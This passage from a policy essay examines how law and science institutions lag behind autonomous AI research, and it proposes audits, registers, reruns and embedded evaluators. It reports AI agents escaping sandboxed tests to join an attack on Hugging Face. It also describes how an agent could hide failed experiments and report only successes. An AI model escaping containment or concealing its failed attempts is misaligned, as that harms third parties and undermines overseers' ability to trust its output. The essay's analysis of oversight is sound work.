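If an NIH grant supported the run, the misconduct rule would cover invented data in any of the papers. It still wouldn't cover the virus paper if the method worked and the paper described it accurately, because research-integrity rules are about false, manipulated or stolen work, not about whether the work is dangerous.

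If the company sold the model to customers in the EU before the run, it would already be a provider under the AI Act, with a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development and use. In the original case, where the sale comes later, it is much less certain that the company had to do this before the run.

### Whether existing rules are enough

Some of these gaps may matter less than they appear to. A model can't rent a data center or sign a contract, so some person or company starts and pays for every run and can be punished if it goes wrong. NSF's new definition treats AI as a tool that an individual uses, and ORI saw no need to require institutions to adopt special AI policies. Ordinary negligence law may also apply. If the company posts the virus paper and someone uses it to hurt people, the victims could sue, and a court might decide that publishing unread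 papers was careless.

Existing rules also have practical advantages. Universities already know how to investigate invented data, and a rule about fabrication doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. A separate offense for AI research might let people escape responsibility by arguing over how autonomous the system was. The existing rules seem largely adequate for false results in publicly funded research, because the researcher answers for the paper whether they invented the data or recklessly published data that an agent invented.

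The argument is weaker when harm is hard to reverse. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents broke out of their isolated environments and got onto the internet. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". It was clear which company had been running the agents, and OpenAI disclosed the incident, but being able to hold the company responsible didn't prevent the attack.

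If the virus paper leaked, everyone would know which company to blame, but here too a lawsuit couldn't undo the harm, because readers would still know the method. Liability can still prevent harm by giving companies a reason to be careful. How well this works depends on whether they expect to be caught and whether they could pay for the damage. A company might reasonably doubt that anyone could trace an attack to one paper among thousands, and no company could fully compensate the victims of a pandemic.

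## Why the capability came before the rules

Institutions have adopted rules on AI and research every year since 2023. The table sets the main ones beside the milestones in automated research.

| Period | Automated research | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None of note | ICMJE and COPE rule out AI authors; Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first safety frameworks |
| January–June 2024 | None of note | The European Commission issues guidelines on generative AI in research; Google DeepMind publishes its first safety framework |
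| July–December 2024 | The AI Scientist writes complete papers (August) | The EU AI Act enters into force (August); US health agencies revise their misconduct rule (September) |
| January–June 2025 | One of The AI Scientist's papers satisfies workshop reviewers; ACL accepts Zochi's paper | The US Copyright Office reports on AI and authorship (January) |
| July–December 2025 | Agents4Science requires AI first authors (October) | NIH limits grant applications; California enacts SB 53 (September); NSF names AI tools in its definition of misconduct (December) |
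| January–June 2026 | FARS writes 166 papers (February) | arXiv announces one-year bans (May); the Commission revises its guidelines (May); a US executive order calls for voluntary early access to models (June) |
| July–December 2026 | Claude proves a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis (August); OpenAI's agents solve the official Navier–Stokes problem (September); a mathematician working with Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis itself (November) | ORI issues guidance on generative AI (August); arXiv limits submitters to two new papers a month (October) |

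Very few of these rules concern research that a system does without a person involved at each step. The exceptions are the developers' own safety frameworks and SB 53, which requires large developers to follow theirs. This gap has several possible explanations, and the dates help to test them.

### How far models move while officials write

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

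If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(24/3.6), or about 100, while officials spent two years writing a rule. If they began today with a rule for systems that can do 27-hour tasks, they would finish when systems could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time human work.

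The EU AI Act took longer, entering into force 40 months after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. Progress was slower then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the growth in time horizons at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025, which comes to somewhat less than a factor of 100 over those 40 months. At the current rate, two years is enough for the same growth.

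The extrapolation assumes that the rate will hold. If it fell back to one doubling every seven months, the two-year factor would be only 11. The factor is also sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But lengthening the doubling time by 10% would give a factor of 67, and shortening it by 10% would give 170.

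The time-horizon measure also assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the assumption held fairly well.

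The most doubtful assumption is that success on these tasks carries over to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the tests useful.

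Horizons also shrink when users need reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a benchmark-based estimate with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimate for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The true gap could be much smaller, because Naam got the benchmark estimate by converting a different index into hours, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a hundredfold longer horizon on METR's tasks might mean a far smaller change in what a system can do in a real laboratory.

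The speed of AI development explains why rules tied to a particular generation of models go out of date, but it explains less well why there are no rules on autonomous research. The Commission revised its guidelines three months after the FARS run began, and ORI issued its guidance three months after that. Both still treated AI as something a researcher uses. Rule-making can also be quick. arXiv changed its rules three times in ten months, and California enacted SB 53 within a year of its introduction, although the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024.

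### Forecasts that were too low

Perhaps officials didn't write rules for autonomous research because they thought it was decades away. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

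| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
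| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The researchers' forecast on the mathematics question was off by about 28 years. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The same forecasters were more accurate about the economy than about what the models could do. They were mostly right that AI would have little visible effect on employment or economic output by now.

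Forecasters who follow the field closely have done better, though some have revised their forecasts too soon. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

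Low expectations probably explain why mathematics had no settled way to credit a machine-found proof when one arrived, but they are a weaker excuse for governments. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Officials could have dismissed this as marketing, but they had almost a year's notice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal, meaning that its system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

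The developers gave even earlier warning in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, treated a model that could do AI research entirely by itself as a critical danger. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, included a section on machine-learning research. Both came out before The AI Scientist had written a paper. But the companies were worried about AI speeding up its own development, and their thresholds don't cover the problem journals now face, which is a flood of ordinary papers that nobody has checked.

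### Products, tools and responsible people

Most of the rules assume a product on the market, a person using a tool, or a person responsible for the work. The EU AI Act grew out of product-safety law, disclosure policies treat AI as a tool, and misconduct rules depend on finding a person at fault. An end-to-end system running inside the company that built it may have no customer, no user directing each step, and no author who has read the result.

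Legal scholars have described this kind of mismatch for other technologies. Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), distinguishes four problems that technical change can cause, and automated research causes all of them:

- *New conduct may need a new law.* Almost no rule requires anyone to watch an internal research run.
- *Nobody is sure how an old law applies.* Lawyers could argue over whether a model used only inside its developer's company is on the EU market.
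- *An old law covers too much or too little.* The US misconduct rule defines plagiarism as taking another person's work, so it doesn't cover taking a model's.
- *An old law loses its purpose.* Authors still promise that they stand behind a paper, but the promise protects readers much less if the author couldn't have checked it.

This explanation fits the dates better than speed does. It predicts that institutions will keep the old categories when they update their rules, and the Commission, ORI and NSF all did. The categories can change, though. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, which made little sense for a model with thousands of uses. Negotiators therefore added separate duties for general-purpose models once those models had become prominent, but research inside a company is much easier to overlook.

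The old categories still work well for deciding whom to punish, but less well for deciding who should check the work before anything goes wrong.

### Exemptions that lawmakers chose

Lawmakers left part of the gap deliberately. According to its recitals, the EU AI Act "should respect freedom of science" and should not undermine research and development. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research from constraint. Lawmakers had good reasons to protect research, since governments have often tried to suppress inconvenient findings, and a research project usually harms nobody until someone applies its results.

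The exemptions made sense when the cost of skilled labor limited how much research anyone could do. A university project involved a few people who worked slowly, knew the risks in their field and discussed their results with colleagues. People do not have the same chances to notice a problem when thousands of agents run for a week. An exemption written for the university project can also apply to the agents, because it depends on the purpose of the work, not on its scale or on who can follow it.

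Deliberate choices explain only some of the missing rules. The EU exemptions leave out much of what a general-purpose model does, whereas California's lawmakers chose to include internal use in SB 53. Officials working on the federal executive order of June 2026 clearly knew about the strongest models and decided against a licensing requirement, so its absence is a policy that people can dispute rather than an oversight.

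### Evidence that the developers hold

A rule that depends on a model's abilities needs someone to measure them. Developers run most of these measurements and decide what to publish. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives a small example. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. The 81-page safety document the company published with GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention this.

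METR's study of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with the company's cooperation. A small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious concern, but the redactions leave lawmakers with a conclusion they can't check.

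Small differences in wording can matter too. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

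Independent tests are also expensive and soon become too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do each task would take 3,200 hours and could cost over a million dollars. If the tasks were four times as long as the best model's horizon, newer models would catch up in about seven months at the current rate of progress. Before METR added harder tasks, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. A legal limit of 24 hours would have been useless for that model, because nobody could have told whether the model exceeded it.

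However, the evidence is poor partly because there are few rules. A legislature can require companies to open their records to an outside evaluator, so the lack of public data better explains why legislatures hesitate over where to set a threshold than why there is no duty to measure.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI is making AI research faster, the gap between capability and rules will tend to widen. The most detailed evidence is METR's uncertain estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's guess that AI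 accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is even more tentative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, states in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and in another that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. But on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the Gemini 4 models' gains and rapid releases, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

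Both accounts may be accurate. The report covered the first of four Gemini 4 models, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after all four had come out. AI could also speed up coding and testing greatly without shortening the whole process much, if researchers still had to wait for long training runs. But a company has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in a newspaper, and outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

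In response to the Anthropic study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about what would follow. He thinks the result rules out the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents AI labor from speeding up research, but that one could still slow research later.

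### What is new about this lag

Many times, laws have come later than the technology they regulate. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in Britain in 1978, and Parliament passed a law to regulate the technique in 1990. Patients and doctors had little legal guidance in the meantime, but the basic procedure changed slowly enough that a law based on a 1984 inquiry still fit it.

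David Collingridge gave the classic account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Ignorance was not the main obstacle in automated research, because the developers described one of the main dangers in their frameworks before the first complete systems appeared. Collingridge's point about dependence fits better, since companies and researchers are already building their work around these systems.

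Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that any policy designed around today's models will come into force after newer ones have replaced them. They want institutions to decide in advance what they will do if AI gains a particular ability, such as reviewing as reliably as experts do. This would shorten the delay, although someone would still have to establish that AI had gained the ability.

The newest part of the problem is that AI can help researchers develop its successors, which in vitro fertilization didn't do. If AI now makes AI research 1.7 times as fast, a rule that takes two years to write will take effect after about 41 months' worth of progress at the old rate. Officials can use AI to draft rules faster, but public consultations, court challenges and votes will still take months.

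## Ways to oversee research that people cannot read in full

Some forms of oversight don't depend on what a particular model can do. Four proposals would let people rely on a large body of research after reading only part of it.

| Proposal | What it records | Who checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A status for each claim | How someone produced and checked the claim | Readers, and programs that follow the links | Time to confirm that the labels are true |
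| Compulsory release and reruns | Code, data, settings and logs | A program that the author doesn't control | Computing time |
| Registration of attempts | Each hypothesis before its test, and how the test ended | Whoever runs the register | Little per entry, but more for enforcement |
| Random audits | The error rate in a sample | Experts | Weeks of expert time |

### A status for each claim

Gusev and Bernal Neira think a fifty-page paper is too large a unit to check. They want journals, preprint servers and funders to support releases in which each claim has its own status: machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling, or reviewed by a person. Readers could then tell a theorem that Lean has verified from a conjecture that nobody has read, which a general disclosure of AI use wouldn't let them do.

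He and colleagues built their testing tool, ARATEST, for a record format that already contains much of this information. Each entry gives the claim, its conditions, the evidence, what would disprove it and which other claims it relies on. Tags separate what a person supplied, what a model proposed and what actually ran. An entry for the image-classifier project might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
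|---|---|
| Claim | Skipping easy pictures halfway through training saves a third of the time |
| Conditions | One type of classifier, three named datasets |
| What would disprove it | A saving below 30% on any of the three |
| Evidence | Timing logs from 15 runs |
| Origin | Topic from a person, hypothesis from a named model version, runs logged by the scaffold |
| Status | Rerun by a program and reviewed by another company's model; no person has read the code |
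| Relies on | The claim that the timer includes the time spent choosing pictures |

If the timer turns out to be faulty, the last field lets a program find every claim that relies on it. The Purdue agents had to recheck all their certified results after finding the fault in their checking program. They kept the old records, so an outsider can follow the correction. Nobody has shown that any of the rejected results was false.

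A status label shows what kind of check took place but not how good it was. "Reviewed by agents" could mean a hostile review by a different company's model or a quick look by the model that wrote the paper. In work by He and colleagues, the research agent also writes the test for its own claim, so it could choose an easy one. They therefore reviewed whether each test matched its claim. Many of the claims they examined need some other kind of check.

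### Compulsory release and automatic reruns

Checks of code and logs have exposed invented results that reviewers would miss by reading the manuscript alone, but only where the files existed. Shen and colleagues classed projects with missing files, nearly half of those they looked at, as unverifiable rather than inconsistent. That is fair in a study, but a journal that did the same would reward authors for leaving out files. A journal that required the files could reject an incomplete package or mark its claims as unchecked.

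The journal would then run the code on its own computers and compare the results with the paper. Shen and colleagues' program, ReAgent, labels each outcome as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. It saves the commands, settings and timestamps for each one, so a person can see why a claim failed.

Reruns should be affordable for small computational studies. Each FARS paper cost $1,120, including finding the idea and writing the text, so repeating only the experiments should cost less. A journal could save more by rerunning only a random tenth of its papers. It couldn't rerun a study that needed nine months of laboratory work, and it often couldn't rerun one that used patient records, because hospitals often can't release them.

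Even a perfect rerun of a paper's code repeats any mistakes in it and doesn't show how many other experiments the author tried. An agent could test a hundred methods, delete all but the best one, and write a clean script that reproduces the reported number exactly.

### Registering every attempt

Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas that don't work, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. On average, five will. A reader who sees only those five papers may think the agent has made five discoveries, but would suspect chance if they knew about the other 95 tests. A single conference acceptance is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the agent made.

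Medicine has a partial solution in trial registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. Similarly, a scaffold could automatically send the hypothesis, the criterion for success and the model version to a public register before the first experiment. It would later add the result or the reason for stopping.

No venue seems to require AI agents to register their experiment plans in advance yet. FARS comes closest to this practice, because it planned its experiments in advance and Tang and colleagues kept the failures. Registering such plans would take little extra work, because the system already writes them.

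The difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. ScientistTwo first tries its ideas on a small part of a benchmark. If a developer called these trials "pilots" and registered only the ideas that survived, the register would miss most of the failures. A better rule would count any run that produces evidence about the hypothesis. An inspector could also look for unregistered work by comparing the registered attempts with the total computing used. According to OpenAI's token figures, its agents used more than half their tokens on work other than the Navier–Stokes proof.

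Agents could also fill a register with thousands of vague hypotheses, so that almost any result would fit one of them. The register would therefore need to list each success beside the total number of attempts by the same system. And the people who maintain a register can't detect experiments run privately on someone else's computers. Journals could refuse to publish unregistered work, but they would have to rely on the author's word about when the work began.

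### Random audits

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of claims from work that agents have reviewed and accepted, then publish the error rate. Manufacturers use the same approach when they have too many goods to inspect one by one.

Suppose experts check *n* randomly chosen claims and catch every error they encounter. If a share *p* of all the claims is wrong, the chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 60 claims, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so if they find no errors, the error rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. This bound is nearly the same whether the sample comes from 1,000 claims or 100,000.

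But experts don't catch every error. If they catch 30%, about the rate in the trials with planted errors, the chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − 0.3*p*)^*n*, and the same clean audit shows only that the error rate is below about 16%. The table shows how many claims they would have to check, without finding an error, to support a stronger conclusion.

| Error rate is below | Claims needed if auditors catch every error | Claims needed if they catch 30% |
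|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 |
| 5% | 59 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |

If the auditors find one error among 60 claims, the 5% limit rises to about 8% and the 16% limit to about 26%. Organizers can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in the sample, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The time needed to check a sample depends on how long each claim takes. Gusev and Bernal Neira allowed three days for each of the 53 Purdue papers and programs. If each contained ten claims, checking a sample of 60 claims would take 18 working days and a sample of 199 would take about 60 days, compared with 160 days for everything. Sampling saves more time as output grows, because checking ten times as many papers in full would take 1,600 days, but the sample could stay the same size.

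Checking a larger sample doesn't help with a kind of error that the auditors always miss. AI auditors are especially likely to miss the same errors as an AI author. The average error rate can also be misleading, because a 2% rate is much worse if the errors are in the main results than if they are in minor ones. Auditors could reduce this problem by sampling the main results separately.

The result of an audit applies only to the models and the field that the experts examined. Gusev and Bernal Neira would let a field assign the review of a type of result to AI agents once audits showed that the agents judged it no worse than people did. People would resume reviewing it if a later audit showed that the agents did worse.

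### When the signer cannot check the work

Many rules rely on a named person to take responsibility. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that someone who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". They also point out that outsiders can't tell a careless signature from a careful one. When research took months of a person's own work, few people could sign for much more than they understood, but someone running agents can now sign for hundreds of papers.

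A signature can still add some safety if the signer has something to lose. At three days per paper, a person working 220 days a year could check about 73 papers. If that person refused to sign anything else, the rule would limit how much unchecked work came out. The protection comes from these refusals, so a signer who approves every paper adds none. If a signer has approved all of 500 papers and an audit suggests that 5% are wrong, the signer has let through about 25 bad papers.

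A chief executive signs a company's accounts without looking at every invoice, relying on internal records and outside auditors. The head of a research project could likewise confirm that the released files are complete, that the system registered every attempt, and that an audit of 60 randomly chosen claims found no errors. One person can check these statements without understanding every paper.

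For Claude's August proof, Jarred Sumner could have confirmed what he had asked for and that Lean accepted the result. Confirming specific facts like these is more useful than vouching for the work in general. If a signature makes readers think someone has read the work, they may skip checks they would otherwise have made. In that case, a label saying that nobody has read it would be safer.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

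Journals and public registers can't oversee research that stays inside a company. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outsiders examine their work from within. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff members from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models |
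| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto reports | Each organization publishes independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

The METR staff have more access than Anthropic's other evaluators and broader rights to publish. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The staff can see unreleased models and internal records that no outside audit would reach. But six people can't read everything that thousands of agents produce, so they too would have to choose what to examine.

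The comparison with bank examiners is also generous to METR, since examiners have legal powers while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it. Even narrow redactions can matter a lot if they remove the most informative evidence, as they did in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require such access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation on the most capable models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

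1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training such a model or start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every leading developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
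5. The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

These rules would apply to a model that writes papers only for its own developer, a case most existing laws barely cover. The waiting period would also give testers time to study a model before its research affected the next model.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which it says helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

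Critics disagree about whether such measures are too weak or too burdensome. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that once AI began improving itself, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

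David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has the opposite objection. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect large companies from competition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half at a company with $10 million. He also thinks the plan can't work for the many small, customized models that businesses use.

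Sacks's objection is a good reason not to apply the same duties to every model. It is less persuasive against a law for the most capable models, especially if the law, like California's, exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. Such an exemption carries a risk, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. Amodei replies to those who prefer voluntary measures that a single company that refuses to join could put the public at risk.

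### Results that are dangerous because they are correct

A dangerous paper can pass every check for accuracy. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when agents both do and review the research, nobody asks whether a result should be produced or published unless people add that step. They cite a drug-discovery model that generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours after researchers changed it to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

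Random audits are poorly suited to finding rare dangerous papers. If one paper in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including one. Requiring every paper to be released could make matters worse by giving everyone the dangerous method.

A different approach is to restrict access to findings and consult a government before disclosing them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies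 now plan to move their own systems to such standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

This gave the public a reason to upgrade without giving attackers instructions, but it also prevented independent researchers from checking the findings. The Record reported that the US government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A confidential check can partly replace public review, but the checkers may have interests of their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for instance, both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes.

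The government may also have tried to slow the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress, in private talks that began in the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the request came from the NSA, which also wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with the agency. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

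The case for pausing is that spies could steal a method before most organizations have upgraded. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried about China in particular. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing research. She wrote that week that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so a pause could also leave other weaknesses undiscovered.

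Her argument supports finding a weakness more strongly than it supports turning that weakness into a practical attack. Defenders mostly need to know which systems to replace, and they can often start replacing them before anyone has built the attack. A narrow pause on building attacks could reduce the danger from theft while still allowing researchers to look for weaknesses.

Companies also need a rule for deciding what to withhold. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the newer standards. VandeHei and Allen report that experts thought the attack would need an impractical amount of computing, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Anthropic has published papers on the mathematics involved, but five days after the disclosure it withheld the methods behind separate findings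 it announced with OpenAI. In their joint statement, the companies don't explain how they decide which results to publish.

VandeHei compares the government's role to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks its cooperation with the companies is sensible. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Amodei's proposal would also let the government block models, but through a defined administrative process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Keeping a dangerous method secret protects the public, but the government could still publish who may order a pause, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal, since none of that would help an attacker.
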